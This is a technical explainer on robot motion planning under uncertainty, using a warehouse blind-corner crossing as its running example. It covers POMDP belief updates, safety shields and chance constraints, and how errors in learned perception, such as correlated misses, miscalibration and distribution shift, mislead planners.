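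The objection is right about the missing duties, but other rules will apply in the meantime. From January 2027, the forklift's brake will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, and it will need outside assessment if it counts as self-evolving. In that case, an assessor will have to judge a trained network without AI-specific requirements in the regulation. Ståhl and Romani also fear that lawmakers will narrow the definition of a safety component, which could take AI-supported braking out of the high-risk category.

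## Planning with an uncertain picture of the world

A safety scanner cannot detect a worker behind a rack, so it is mainly the planner that sets the robot's speed at a blind corner. The planner must weigh the chance that a worker is there against the time lost by slowing down. Roboticists often model such choices as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the robot must act even though its sensors reveal only part of the situation. *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) surveys the model's use in tasks ranging from warehouse navigation to grasping.

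### The parts of the model

| Part | Meaning | At the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| States | Everything that matters to the decision, visible or not | The robot's position and speed, and whether a worker is in the side aisle |
| Actions | What the robot can do | Keep its speed, slow down, stop, or edge forward to look |
| Observations | What the sensors can report | "Person" or "nobody" |
| Transition model | The probability of each next state, given the present state and the action | How far the robot moves, and how likely a worker is to step out |
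| Observation model | The probability of each report in each state | How often the detector misses people or raises false alarms |
| Reward | A score for each state and action | A small loss for every second, and a gain for reaching the dock |

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so designers must include anything with a lasting influence in the state. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models a situation similar to the crossing, in which a vehicle passes an obstacle that may hide a pedestrian. The pedestrian's existence, position and intentions are all uncertain.

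In a POMDP, the robot's belief *b* covers the whole state, not just the robot's own position. After each action *a* and observation *o*, the robot updates this belief by Bayes' rule:

*b*′(*s*′) = *P*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) · Σₛ *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*) / *η*

The sum predicts how the state has changed since the last update. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the new observation is likely. Dividing by *η*, the total probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every belief. The planner searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

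### One look at the crossing

Suppose a worker is near the corner of the side aisle on 10% of the robot's approaches. The robot edges forward until its camera covers that spot. The detector detects 90% of the people in such views and raises a false alarm in 5% of the views with nobody in them. The robot looks once, and the detector detects nobody.

| | Worker there | Nobody there |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the look | 10% | 90% |
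| Probability that the detector reports nobody | 10% | 95% |
| Product of the two | 1.0% | 85.5% |
| Belief after the look (product divided by 86.5%) | 1.2% | 98.8% |

The belief that a worker is present falls to about 1.2%. It stays above zero because the detector misses one worker in ten. If the detector had reported a person, the belief would have risen only to 67%, because empty aisles are so common that false alarms make up a third of all alarms.

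A chance constraint requires the probability of an unsafe event to stay below a chosen limit. Suppose the limit is 0.5% per crossing, and the designer assumes that a robot crossing at 1.5 m/s would hit any worker who is there. The risk after one clear look is then 1.2%, so the planner must reject that speed. The robot can slow to about 0.74 m/s, from which it can stop within half a metre, or it can look again. A second clear look would lower the probability that a worker is there to 0.12% if the detector's errors on the two looks were independent, but they often are not.

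This answer depends on the model's other assumptions and on how much time passes after a look. If only 40% of the workers at the corner would step into the robot's path, the risk after one look is 0.46%, and the robot may keep its speed. If a new worker reaches the corner with a probability of 0.2% per second, the belief rises from 0.12% back above 0.5% in about two seconds, and the robot has to look again.

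A collision limit of 0.5% per crossing keeps the arithmetic simple but is far too lax for a warehouse. At ten crossings an hour, it would allow one collision every 20 hours on average. The experiments described below mostly use limits of 1% or 5%, so they test whether a planner can keep to a limit, but no site should accept risks that high.

### Why looking can be worth a detour

Gathering information earns no reward in itself, but it can improve the next decision enough to justify the delay. Lauri and colleagues illustrate this with the Tiger problem, a standard teaching example. An agent stands before two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a treasure. Opening the treasure door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger door loses 100. Listening deducts 1 point and correctly indicates which door hides the tiger 85% of the time.

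Opening a door at random scores −45 points on average. After one listen, opening the door that seems safe scores −6.5 on average. After two listens that agree, it scores about +6.7, so the agent should listen more than once even though listening loses points.

A navigating robot may have to travel to get the information it needs. *ConstrainedZero* (Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues, 2024) uses a benchmark called LightDark, in which an agent has to stop at position 0 but gets its clearest position readings near a light at position 10. An agent unsure of its position may do best to visit the light first and then come back. A warehouse robot might swing to the far side of its aisle before a crossing so that it can see further round the rack. *OA-NBV* (2026) automates this kind of move for a robot with only a partial view of a person. The software scores the reachable viewpoints by how much of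 the person each would reveal, and the robot drives to the best one.

*Learning Occlusion-aware Decision-making from Agent Interaction via Active Perception* (2024) applies the idea to driving. Its learned planner slows down near hidden areas to observe what is there. Its collision rates were 37%, 46% and 77% lower than those of a planner that reacts only to visible road users, which is an easy baseline to beat. A stronger baseline, which assumed the worst case for every hidden area, crossed very slowly or froze when much of the view was blocked.

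Some planning methods that require little computation cannot account for the benefit of gathering information. QMDP, a common approximation, assumes that all uncertainty will vanish after the next action, so it assigns no extra value to actions that would reduce that uncertainty.

### How planners cope with the size of the problem

Exact methods work backwards from the last decision. For each possible plan, they store a list of the expected rewards from each state. The value of a belief is the highest of these lists' averages, with each state weighted by its probability under the belief. With |*A*| actions and |Ω| possible observations, *n* lists for one horizon can grow to |*A*| · *n*^|Ω| lists for a horizon one step longer.

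The Tiger problem has three actions and two observations, so the count can grow from 3 to 27, then 2,187, then 14 million. Software can discard lists that are never the best, but Lauri and colleagues still put the limit of exact methods at a few dozen states. Even a coarse model of the crossing, with 400 floor cells, eight robot headings, and a worker who is absent or in any of the cells, has 1.28 million states.

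Online planners reduce the work by planning only from the current belief, a step at a time. A complete search is still too large, because the tree branches on every action and every observation. With five actions and four observations, there are about ten trillion possible histories ten steps ahead. Partially Observable Monte Carlo Planning (POMCP) therefore samples the tree. It represents the belief by a set of particles, each of which is one possible state. In most particles the side aisle might be empty, while in a few a worker is two metres from the corner. The planner repeats four steps thousands of times:

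1. It draws one particle at random and treats it as the true state.
2. It simulates a path down the tree, choosing actions that have done well so far or that it has seldom tried.
3. When it reaches the edge of the tree, it adds a new node and simulates the rest of the run with a simple policy, such as random moves.
4. It uses the total reward to update the average at every node on the path.

The robot then carries out the best first action, takes an observation and plans again. Designers need only a simulator for this, not explicit formulas for every probability. DESPOT, another widely used planner, fixes a limited number of random scenarios in advance and searches only the branches that occur in them, so the tree doesn't branch on every possible observation. According to Lauri and colleagues, POMCP can waste computation deep in a branch that looked promising early on. DESPOT avoids this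 more easily but exploits good branches less aggressively.

Both methods approach the best policy as the number of samples grows without limit, but a moving robot has only a fraction of a second to plan. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) describes rigorous guarantees for a finite number of samples as an open problem for planners like POMCP, and offers a variant that has them. These guarantees bound the error in the estimated reward, but don't establish whether the robot will collide.

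Sampling is especially likely to miss rare dangers. If the estimated probability that a worker is in the aisle is 0.12% and the planner uses 1,000 particles, there is a 29% chance that no particle contains a worker, and the search then treats the aisle as certainly empty. With 10,000 particles, that chance falls to about one in 200,000.

### Four ways to add safety

The simplest way to discourage collisions is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each one. Suppose that slowing for the corner takes two extra seconds, and the designer sets the collision penalty at 100 seconds. After one clear look, the expected penalty for driving on is 1.2 seconds, less than the delay from slowing, so the planner drives on. With a penalty of 1,000 seconds, it would slow down. The penalty therefore sets an implicit limit on collision risk, equal to the delay divided by the penalty. This limit shifts whenever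 somebody changes the value placed on time, for instance to clear a backlog before a lorry leaves.

Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023), in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, give an extreme example. Their robot earns 1,000 points for reaching a flag and loses 1 point per step and 5 per collision. A collision therefore loses the robot only as many points as five steps, and POMCP produced a route that ran into an obstacle.

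Designers can instead keep safety out of the reward and limit the expected value of a separate safety measure, such as the number of seconds per shift that the robot spends within a metre of a person. They then don't have to convert harm into seconds of delay. But the average is the same for a robot that spends ten seconds too close in every shift and one that spends 1,000 seconds too close in one shift out of a hundred.

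A chance constraint limits the probability of failure itself. Moss and colleagues apply it to the whole run, so the planner maximises expected reward while keeping the probability of any failure during the run below a limit Δ. The plan "look once, then drive if the aisle seems clear" has a 1% risk, measured before looking, because a worker is there one time in ten and the detector misses one worker in ten. On a longer route, the planner can divide the allowed risk among crossings. A limit of 0.5% over ten crossings allows 0.05% at each, or more at the crossings where speed saves the most time and less at the others.

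RAO\*, a search method, returns the best policy that meets the chance constraint, according to *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* (2026). It was designed for problems with discrete states, actions and observations, and larger problems need approximations. The constraint counts every failure equally, so the planner will not favor a gentler collision when one is unavoidable unless the reward covers impact speed.

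A shield removes actions after which safety cannot be assured, and the planner chooses among the rest. The strictest kind requires the probability of reaching an unsafe state to be zero, so it considers only which states are possible, not how likely they are. At the crossing, a worker could still be present however many times the robot looks and sees no one, so this shield would never let the robot pass at 1.5 m/s.

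| Rule | After one clear look (1.2%) | After two clear looks (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|
| Collision penalty of 100 s | Drive on | Drive on |
| Collision penalty of 1,000 s | Slow down | Drive on |
| Chance constraint of 0.5% at this crossing | Slow down or look again | Drive on |
| Shield that allows no risk | Slow down | Slow down |

### What three planners achieved in tests

Sheng, Parker and Feng built a zero-risk shield for POMCP. Before the robot starts, their software computes a winning region, the collection of sets of possible states from which some policy is certain to reach the goal without entering an unsafe state. During planning, the shield removes any action that could take the robot outside this region. For example, suppose the robot could be in either of two neighbouring cells on a slippery floor, where one move in five overshoots by a cell. Moving east could leave it in any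 of three cells, one of which holds an obstacle, so the shield removes that move.

The experiments covered four versions of the shield on three kinds of grid problem: avoiding obstacles, avoiding obstacles without running out of fuel, and collecting rocks of unknown quality. Results were averaged over ten runs per setting, with 40,000 simulations for each decision. The robot never entered an unsafe state with any shield that the software managed to compute, whereas without a shield it did so an average of 0.5 to 192 times per run, depending on the setting.

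The researchers abandoned attempts to compute one shield for the whole problem in three of the nine settings because each took more than an hour. Splitting the problem into smaller areas, such as the rooms of a building, extended the method to 1.2 million states. The planner usually earned more reward when the shield checked actions throughout the simulated future than when it checked only the next action. In the largest rock problem, the planner scored 540 points with the deeper check and −119 with the shallow one. Without a shield, it scored 1,008 but averaged 1.9 unsafe visits per run.

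Ten runs could easily miss a rare failure, so the case for safety rests mainly on the proof. The proof relies on the planner tracking every possible state, but POMCP tracks only a sample of states, called particles. The researchers acknowledge that this sample can miss an unsafe state and recommend using a sufficiently large particle set.

That shield works only for obstacles that stay still. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to pedestrians. A neural network predicts each person's next three positions. Conformal prediction then uses past prediction errors to bound the error in each predicted position, which gives a circle around it. The shield removes actions that could bring the robot too close to a circle. In the tests, a simulated robot crossed grids among 35 to 200 pedestrians who followed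 the recorded tracks of real people. The target was to keep the required distance at least 95% of the time.

Over 100 runs per setting, the robot kept its distance 95.1% to 98.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% to 94.4% without a shield and 93.1% to 96.9% with a shield that treated the predictions as exact. Each decision took slightly longer, 0.35 seconds instead of 0.28, and a robot moving at 1.5 m/s covers about half a metre in that time.

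The percentages make the improvement look larger than it was in the densest crowd. With 200 pedestrians, the unshielded robot was too close for 10.5% of a 39.6-second trip, or about 4.2 seconds. The shielded robot was too close for 4.9% of a 74.3-second trip, or about 3.6 seconds. The shield nearly doubled the length of the trip but reduced the time spent too close by only about half a second. The guarantee applies to an average over time, so it allows violations on every trip as long as they are short. It also assumes that the robot can see every pedestrian, so it does not cover the worker behind the rack.

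ConstrainedZero, a planner by Moss and colleagues, uses a chance constraint, which limits the probability of failure. Its neural network takes a summary of the belief and estimates the future reward, the most promising actions and the probability of failure. The researchers train the network on simulated runs, then use it to guide a tree search. If an action has an immediate failure probability *p* and the network estimates a later failure probability *p*′, the combined risk is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*′. The search rejects actions whose estimated risk exceeds the limit.

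Sometimes every action exceeds it. ConstrainedZero then raises the limit for that belief until at least one action qualifies, and adjusts it again as the search gathers more estimates. The planner can therefore loosen its own limit, which a safety engineer would want to know about. This adjustment had a large effect in the tests:

| Task | Failure limit | Failures with adjustment | Failures with a fixed limit |
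|---|---|---|---|
| LightDark | 1% | 1% | 66% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 1% | 0% | 3% |
| Underground storage of CO₂ | 5% | 5% | 69% |

For comparison, Moss and colleagues ran the same planner on LightDark with collision-style penalties of 10 to 1,000 points instead of the constraint. ConstrainedZero achieved a better trade-off between reward and failures than the penalized version did at any penalty tested, and it didn't require a search for the right penalty.

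Each figure comes from 100 runs. The single failure in LightDark is consistent with a true failure rate between 0.03% and 5.4% (95% confidence), so it does not establish that the planner met its 1% limit. The planner also applies that limit to the network's learned estimate of failure. When the researchers chose actions in LightDark using only this estimate, the agent failed 80% of the time. None of the three tasks involves a robot driving among people.

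### What followed in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers avoid using probabilities for hidden areas. *Occlusion-Aware Consistent Model Predictive Control for Robot Navigation in Occluded Obstacle-Dense Environments* (2025) argues that POMDPs are hard to solve in real time and that reliable probabilities are difficult to obtain in cluttered spaces. It discusses an alternative in which the planner calculates everywhere a hidden person could have reached and keeps clear of that area. This planner doesn't need the 10% prior for the crossing, but it has to slow down at every blind corner, including those nobody uses.

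Others have tried to make shields less strict by allowing a small risk. The usual method blocks an action if it raises the probability of failure by more than a chosen factor. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this does not guarantee any limit on the overall risk, because individually acceptable risks add up. For example, a 0.3% risk at each of 40 crossings comes to more than 11% over the route.

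They also prove that no shield can both enforce a probability limit and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose traffic sends the robot into aisle A or aisle B with equal probability, hurrying in either aisle always causes a collision, and the limit on the probability of collision is 50%. A policy that hurries in only one aisle meets the limit, but one that hurries in both always collides. When the robot starts to hurry in A, the shield cannot observe what the robot would have done in B, so it must either forbid a safe policy or risk allowing an unsafe one.

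Heck and colleagues therefore build shields step by step from recorded decisions, allowing more actions as the records grow but never exceeding the limit. In experiments, these shields were much more permissive than the other safe designs. However, they can need very large records, and the theory assumes that the robot observes the state fully.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use labelled test data to estimate how often a learned detector gives each answer in each state, with a confidence interval for each rate. If the warehouse detector found 90 of 100 people in tests and raised 5 false alarms in 100 empty views, the 95% intervals would be about 82–95% and 2–11%. After the detector reports no one once, the belief that a worker is present could be anywhere from 0.55% to 2.2%. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough under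 every belief in the range.

The experiments used 200 simulations per condition, with data from an aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera and a grid problem in which many positions look alike. Each shield ran at the setting that gave the fewest failures. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action.

| Shield | Taxiing | Grid with obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Checks every belief in the range | 25.5% failed, 21.5% stuck | 6% failed, 80% stuck |
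| Checks one best-estimate belief | 35.5% failed, 15.5% stuck | 16% failed, 52% stuck |
| Checks only which states are possible | Almost every run stuck | About 1–2% failed, 98–99% stuck |

Allowing for uncertain error rates reduced failures, but a vehicle that leaves its safe limits in a quarter of runs is far from fit for use. A wheeled robot that gets stuck usually harms nobody, but it would be useless if it got stuck in four runs out of five. The formal guarantee weakens with every decision. If each action is safe with 95% probability, the guarantee for 20 actions is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. The full method was also too slow for the two largest of the four test problems.

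### When the model does not match the building

Heck and colleagues state that a shield keeps an agent safe "within the assumed model", and this qualification applies to every planner in this section. Experts write the transition and observation models or learn them from data, and the planner cannot check them independently. If the model leaves out a possibility, such as a second worker lying on the floor, the belief gives it zero probability, and Bayes' rule can never raise that probability.

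*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measures how much error in the observation model a finished policy can tolerate. In the Tiger problem, changing the observation probabilities by 0.3 percentage points can reduce the policy's value by 5%, and a change of 4.7 points can reduce it by 85%. In a problem where a rover samples rocks, a 5% loss requires a change of 14 points. A warehouse designer could run the same analysis on the crossing to find out how accurately they need to know the detector's miss rate.

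Data from the site can correct some errors. Lauri and colleagues describe an early indoor robot whose designers, Koenig and Simmons, used its recorded actions and observations to re-estimate its map, sensor and motion models. This works best for frequent events, like wheel slip, and worst when the detector misses a worker, because the robot then records an empty aisle.

*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) offers a guarantee for the robot's true motion even when the model of that motion is wrong. The guarantee assumes that new planning problems come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and it holds only on average over them. For example, a robot that failed at five of ten blind crossings and none of 90 open ones would still meet a 5% failure limit.

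Suppose the detector finds 90% of people in tests but only half of those at this corner, where cartons cover their legs. If it looks twice and detects no one, there is still a 3% chance that a worker is there. The planner, using the 90% figure from the tests, calculates a 0.12% chance and lets the robot cross at full speed.

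## How errors of learned perception mislead a planner

The planner's observation model for the crossing assumes that the detector misses 10% of the people in view and raises a false alarm in 5% of empty views. Bayes' rule gives the right belief only if these rates hold for the robot's current view and the errors on successive looks are independent given the true state. Neural detectors usually break both conditions.

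Error rates depend on where the robot stands and what surrounds the object. In *Modelling Observation Correlations for Active Exploration and Robust Object Detection*, Velez, Hemann and colleagues (2014) recorded a door detector's output from a grid of positions and found that the most informative views were directly in front of the door, 8 to 10 metres away. The detector performed poorly in their test building, where it mistook unfamiliar structures for doors. They noted that retraining would help, but the problem returns in the next new building. A 10% miss rate for the warehouse detector is likewise an average over easy and hard views.

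### When a second look adds nothing

After one look that detects no worker near the corner, the estimated probability that one is there is 1.2%, above the 0.5% limit. If the errors are independent, a second such look from almost the same place lowers it to about 0.12%, and the robot may then cross at 1.5 m/s.

But suppose the network missed the worker because cartons cover the worker's legs. A tenth of a second later the cartons are still there, and the network computes nearly the same output from nearly the same image. If the cartons make it miss the worker every time, the second report adds no information and the belief should stay at 1.2%. A planner that assumes the two reports are independent drives on with more than twice the allowed risk.

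Velez and colleagues explain that detector errors are independent only given both the object and its surroundings, including things like lighting and clutter that planners rarely model. The simpler of their two corrections treats looks from the same spot as fully correlated and looks from three or more metres apart as independent:

*b*_new = *α* · *b*_ind + (1 − *α*) · *b*_old, with *α* = *d* / 3 m, up to a maximum of 1

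Here *d* is the distance to the nearest earlier viewpoint, *b*_old is the belief before the new look, and *b*_ind is the belief that Bayes' rule would give for independent errors. If the warehouse robot moves 1.5 m between looks, the belief falls only to 0.64%. The robot has to move about 1.9 m to bring the belief below 0.5%, and by then it may already be in the crossing. The three-metre distance suited a door detector, so a warehouse designer would have to measure the equivalent distance for detecting people behind racks.

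In a simulated building with two text signs and two objects that could be mistaken for signs, a more flexible version averaged 93% precision (the share of accepted signs that were real) over 20 runs. A POMDP planner that assumed independence averaged 54% and took a shorter route, because it became confident too early. In a larger test with four doors, however, the planner that assumed independence had higher precision than the simpler correction, 70% against 53%, although it found fewer of the doors. That planner also used a coarse 2.5-metre grid, so neither comparison isolates the effect of correlation.

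Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026) address the same problem in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, for a mobile robot that uses a vision-language model to recognise hazards such as wet floors. They set aside part of the allowed risk for situations in which the model cannot detect the hazard, and assume a deliberately low detection probability in all other situations. If the warehouse network could never detect 2% of workers, those workers would use up 0.2 percentage points of the 0.5% limit, however often the robot looked.

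Adding another network helps less than one might hope. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained networks to classify small images, varying the training data, the architecture and the starting weights. Even for the most diverse networks, the correlation between errors was close to 0.60. For two detectors that each miss a share *p* of people, with correlation *ρ* between their misses:

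*P*(both miss) = *p*² + *ρ* · *p*(1 − *p*)

If each network misses the worker 10% of the time (*p*) and their misses have a correlation of 0.6 (*ρ*), both miss the worker 6.4% of the time, compared with 1% if their errors were independent. When both report nobody at the crossing, the planner's belief that a worker is there is still about 0.8%. Special training could remove the correlation on average, but it made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks data from different simulated sensors worked better, though not as well as independent errors would.

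Those were toy images. A camera and a laser scanner on a real robot may differ more, but they can still fail together. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points to frozen frames and delays that corrupt data before the software combines it, and to outside disturbances that coincide with a worn or misaligned sensor.

### Misses that come in runs

A single missed frame rarely matters to a robot that processes ten frames a second. Suppose a worker stands in full view 3 m ahead. The robot needs 1.6 m to stop from 1.5 m/s, so it has a little under a second, or about ten frames, to detect the worker before it must brake. If the detector misses the worker in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, the chance of missing ten frames in a row is one in ten billion.

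*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) instead models detection as a Markov chain that switches between "detected" and "missed". One setting controls the share of time spent in each state, and another controls how long each spell lasts. If the warehouse detector still misses 10% of frames, but each spell of misses lasts ten frames on average, the chance of missing any given ten consecutive frames is about 4%. A test that reports only the 10% cannot distinguish these two detectors. The safety scanner would probably detect this worker anyway, but it might not detect a load that juts out above its beam.

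Trackers keep a record of objects from frame to frame, so they can bridge short gaps in detection. In a scenario from *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), the tracker drops a stopped car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A gap can also cause harm after the object reappears. In the highway simulations of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), the vehicle ahead disappeared from perception for more than 0.4 seconds, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. The vehicle had reappeared before the collision, but the controller treated it as a new object and braked 0.6 seconds late on average.

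### What a confidence score leaves out

Most detectors attach a score between 0 and 1 to each detection. A planner can treat this score as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the detections scored 0.9 are correct. A network's structure does not ensure calibration. Engineers can correct the scores with labelled data, but a single correction for all views is right only on average. Suppose that detections scored 0.9 are correct 95% of the time in open aisles and 45% of the time at cluttered corners. If nine in ten of them come from open aisles, the overall figure is 90%, but the planner will greatly overestimate how likely the detections at corners are to be correct.

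Velez and colleagues record how often each score occurs from each viewpoint, with and without a door present, and use those frequencies as the observation model instead of treating the score as a probability. This requires labelled data from every kind of view. Correcting the scores also does not help when the network misses a worker entirely, because there is no detection to score.

Even perfectly calibrated scores can produce a wrong belief when a planner combines them. *Robust Task-Aware State Estimation from Pre-trained Perception* (2026) describes a controlled test in which each score was exactly right on its own, but a shared disturbance caused several errors at once. The software multiplied the scores as if they were independent, and acting on the single most likely state failed badly. Planning for a set of plausible states kept the intended coverage, but the set was up to 4.6 times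 as large as it would have been with the correct joint probabilities, which would make a robot more cautious.

### How the robot's own driving changes the error rate

Engineers can measure a detector carefully, on the right robot in the right building, and still get a figure that does not apply once the planner uses it. Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, call this closed-loop distribution shift. It arises in four steps:

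1. Engineers drive the robot with one policy and record what the detector reports and where the obstacles really are.
2. They calculate a miss rate or an error margin from these recordings.
3. They give the result to the planner, which now drives differently.
4. The robot reaches different positions and sees obstacles from different angles, so the calculated figure no longer describes its errors.

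For example, suppose the warehouse detector finds 95% of people when the robot is in the middle of the aisle, but only 70% when it drives close to the left-hand rack, where it sees them at an awkward angle.

| Policy | Views from mid-aisle | Views from beside the rack | People detected overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| During calibration | 80% | 20% | 90% |
| After calibration | 20% | 80% | 75% |

The miss rate has risen from 10% to 25%, even though the detector and the difficulty of each view are unchanged. After one look that detects nobody, the belief should now be 2.8% instead of 1.2%. Statisticians call this kind of change a covariate shift. *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) treats motion prediction this way but adds that errors can drift even within one region of similar states, because the policy also changes which of those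 states occur.

People add a further complication because they react to the robot. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) considers a controller given a larger safety margin after calibration. Pedestrians or other road users respond to its new behaviour, which changes the prediction errors used to set the margin. Recalibrating changes the controller again, so the errors can change again. The proposed goal is a margin that remains valid for the behaviour it produces.

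Dixit and colleagues compared their method with one that calibrated a chair detector on its average error across positions. In 100 new simulated rooms, the average-based method exceeded its permitted misdetection rate at every level tested. Changes in how the robot drove may explain only part of this. A run counted as a failure if the detector marked any part of an obstacle as free space at any moment, and a detector with a low average error can still do that once in a long run.

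Imitation learning, in which a network learns to drive by copying an expert, has the same problem. The network trains on situations the expert encountered. A small steering error takes the robot somewhere the expert never went, and with no example to follow, the network is likely to make another error. Suppose it has a 1% chance of making its first wrong move at each step, and every move after that is also wrong. Over 20 steps it will make about two wrong moves on average, compared with 0.2 if it could recover after each mistake. A common remedy is to let the network drive, have the expert label the situations it reaches, and train it again.

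The worker's true position does not depend on how the robot drives, so engineers can test the detector from robot positions that no policy has yet chosen. Dixit and colleagues' method calibrates for the worst error over many such positions.

Other guarantees hold only if the robot drives as it did when the data were collected. In *Gaussian Mixture-Based Inverse Perception Contract for Uncertainty-Aware Robot Navigation*, Du, Kim and Lyu (2026) train a network to predict regions that should contain the real obstacles. Their proof treats whole trials as independent, which allows frames within a trial to be correlated, but it also assumes that one fixed controller drove every trial. A planner that steers around the predicted regions may drive quite differently from that controller. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) accounts for such differences by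 adding an allowance each time the policy changes, but the designer needs a bound on how much the error can differ between the old and new policies from the same starting point.

### Scoring perception by its effect on the plan

Researchers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP), which combines missed objects and false alarms across object classes into one number. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) objects that such scores weight all errors equally, and *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that they give little information about where a detector fails. A warehouse detector could improve its mAP by finding more people at the far end of the aisle while getting worse at finding people at the corner.

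*Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* proposes scoring each error by how hard the vehicle would have to brake or steer to avoid a collision. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot needs to brake at 0.44 m/s² to avoid hitting a worker 3 m ahead. If it first detects the worker at 1.2 m, it needs to brake at 1.5 m/s², which is more than its brakes can deliver.

*Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) separates safe from unsafe misdetections and counts only objects that affect the planned motion. It also leaves out hidden objects. This is a fair way to score a detector, which cannot see through a rack, but the score does not measure the risk to a worker hidden around a blind corner.

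How much an error matters also depends on the planner. *The Decision Value of Perception Compute* (2026) tested two published driving planners on 1,440 traffic states, using a low-compute and a high-compute detection mode that differed by 0.12 in the share of objects found. One planner, a simple car-following rule, changed its response in too few states for the researchers to compare which states mattered to each planner.

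Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Check Your Blind Spots*, use the planner to decide where a camera image needs close inspection. Their software detects objects at low resolution and calculates a braking action. It then adds an imaginary vehicle at each point on a grid and checks whether the action would change. The sensitive places are:

*Z* = { *x* : *π*(*S* ∪ {*o*ₓ}) ≠ *π*(*S*) }

where *S* is the set of detected objects, *π* the planner and *o*ₓ an imaginary object in state *x*. The software runs the detector again at higher resolution on these places and on the detections that justify the current action, and repeats until the action settles. At the crossing, an imaginary worker just around the corner would change the robot's action, while one two aisles away would not.

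The researchers measured how often the method chose the same action as a detector that processed the whole image at the higher resolution. They also used human annotations to check whether the method braked at all in each episode that required braking.

| Driving dataset | Same action, all frames | Same action when the first pass missed the decisive object | Required braking episodes in which it braked |
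|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 98.7% | 87.9% | 67.3% |
| Argoverse 2 | 98.2% | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| Argoverse-HD | 97.5% | 94.4% | 49.3% |

It needed only about a quarter of the pixels. The figures in the first column are high partly because 76% to 90% of the frames required no braking. Those in the last column are much lower because the higher-resolution detector, which set the standard for agreement, missed 18% to 48% of the episodes. A perception system can therefore match a better one almost perfectly and still fail to brake when it should.

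Checking the sensitive places recovered some objects that the first pass had missed, but it found only 24% to 45% of the missed pedestrians and cyclists that mattered. When the researchers instead chose regions by the detector's own uncertainty, using the same number of pixels, they corrected fewer wrong actions than when they processed the whole image at a moderately higher resolution.

### Rare events and the shape of the error

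A planner that must keep the probability of collision very low needs to know how often large errors occur, but ordinary data rarely show this. Researchers therefore often assume that errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. In the Caltech thesis *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, Cheng (2021) tested that assumption on predictions of how cars move.

The data came from highD, a dataset of car trajectories recorded on German motorways. For each test trajectory, Cheng gathered training trajectories from nearly identical situations and fitted a distribution to them. Cheng then used the distribution to draw a region that the car should leave with probability *δ*, and counted how often test cars left it within two seconds. The models were tested under favourable conditions, including being given each car's target lane.

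The Gaussian model was reasonable down to a *δ* of about 1% but highly inaccurate below that. Mixtures of two to four Gaussians did no better at low *δ*. Quantile regression, which estimates the boundary of the region without assuming a bell shape, did better than the Gaussian for *δ* above 10% but got worse quickly below that. If a robot makes a new prediction every two seconds with a *δ* of 1%, someone will leave the predicted region every 200 seconds on average. Not every such event is a collision, but Cheng estimates that human drivers achieve a *δ* of 10⁻⁸ or better, and found no published planner tested below 10⁻³.

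Predicting a *δ* ten times smaller with the same accuracy took quantile regression ten times as many trajectories. If this trend continued to 10⁻⁸, the training data would have to cover trillions of kilometres of driving. For comparison, all cars and trucks in the United States drove about five trillion kilometres in 2018. The projection extends far beyond the measured range, but Cheng also cites a theoretical lower bound that scales the same way, so a better model is unlikely to avoid the problem.

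These results concern the movement of cars, and Cheng is more hopeful about sensing. If a laser-based detector and a camera-based one each fail once in 10,000 cases, independently of each other, they fail together once in 100 million. The argument depends almost entirely on independence. With the correlation of 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between image classifiers, both would fail about once in 17,000 cases. Even a correlation of 0.0001 would double the joint failure rate, and showing that the correlation is smaller than that would take an enormous number of tests.

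Cheng proposes assigning people limited responsibilities, such as following through on a signalled lane change, instead of treating every human movement as random. A warehouse could similarly require workers to stop at marked crossings, but the robot would then depend on them to do so.

### Putting the network inside the POMDP

A designer can put the trained network itself into the planner's model instead of summarising the detector by an error rate. *Point-Based Value Iteration for POMDPs with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) does this for networks that sort their input into a few classes. Such a network always assigns the same input to the same class. For common network types, software can compute which inputs produce each class. These inputs form polyhedra, which are regions with flat sides.

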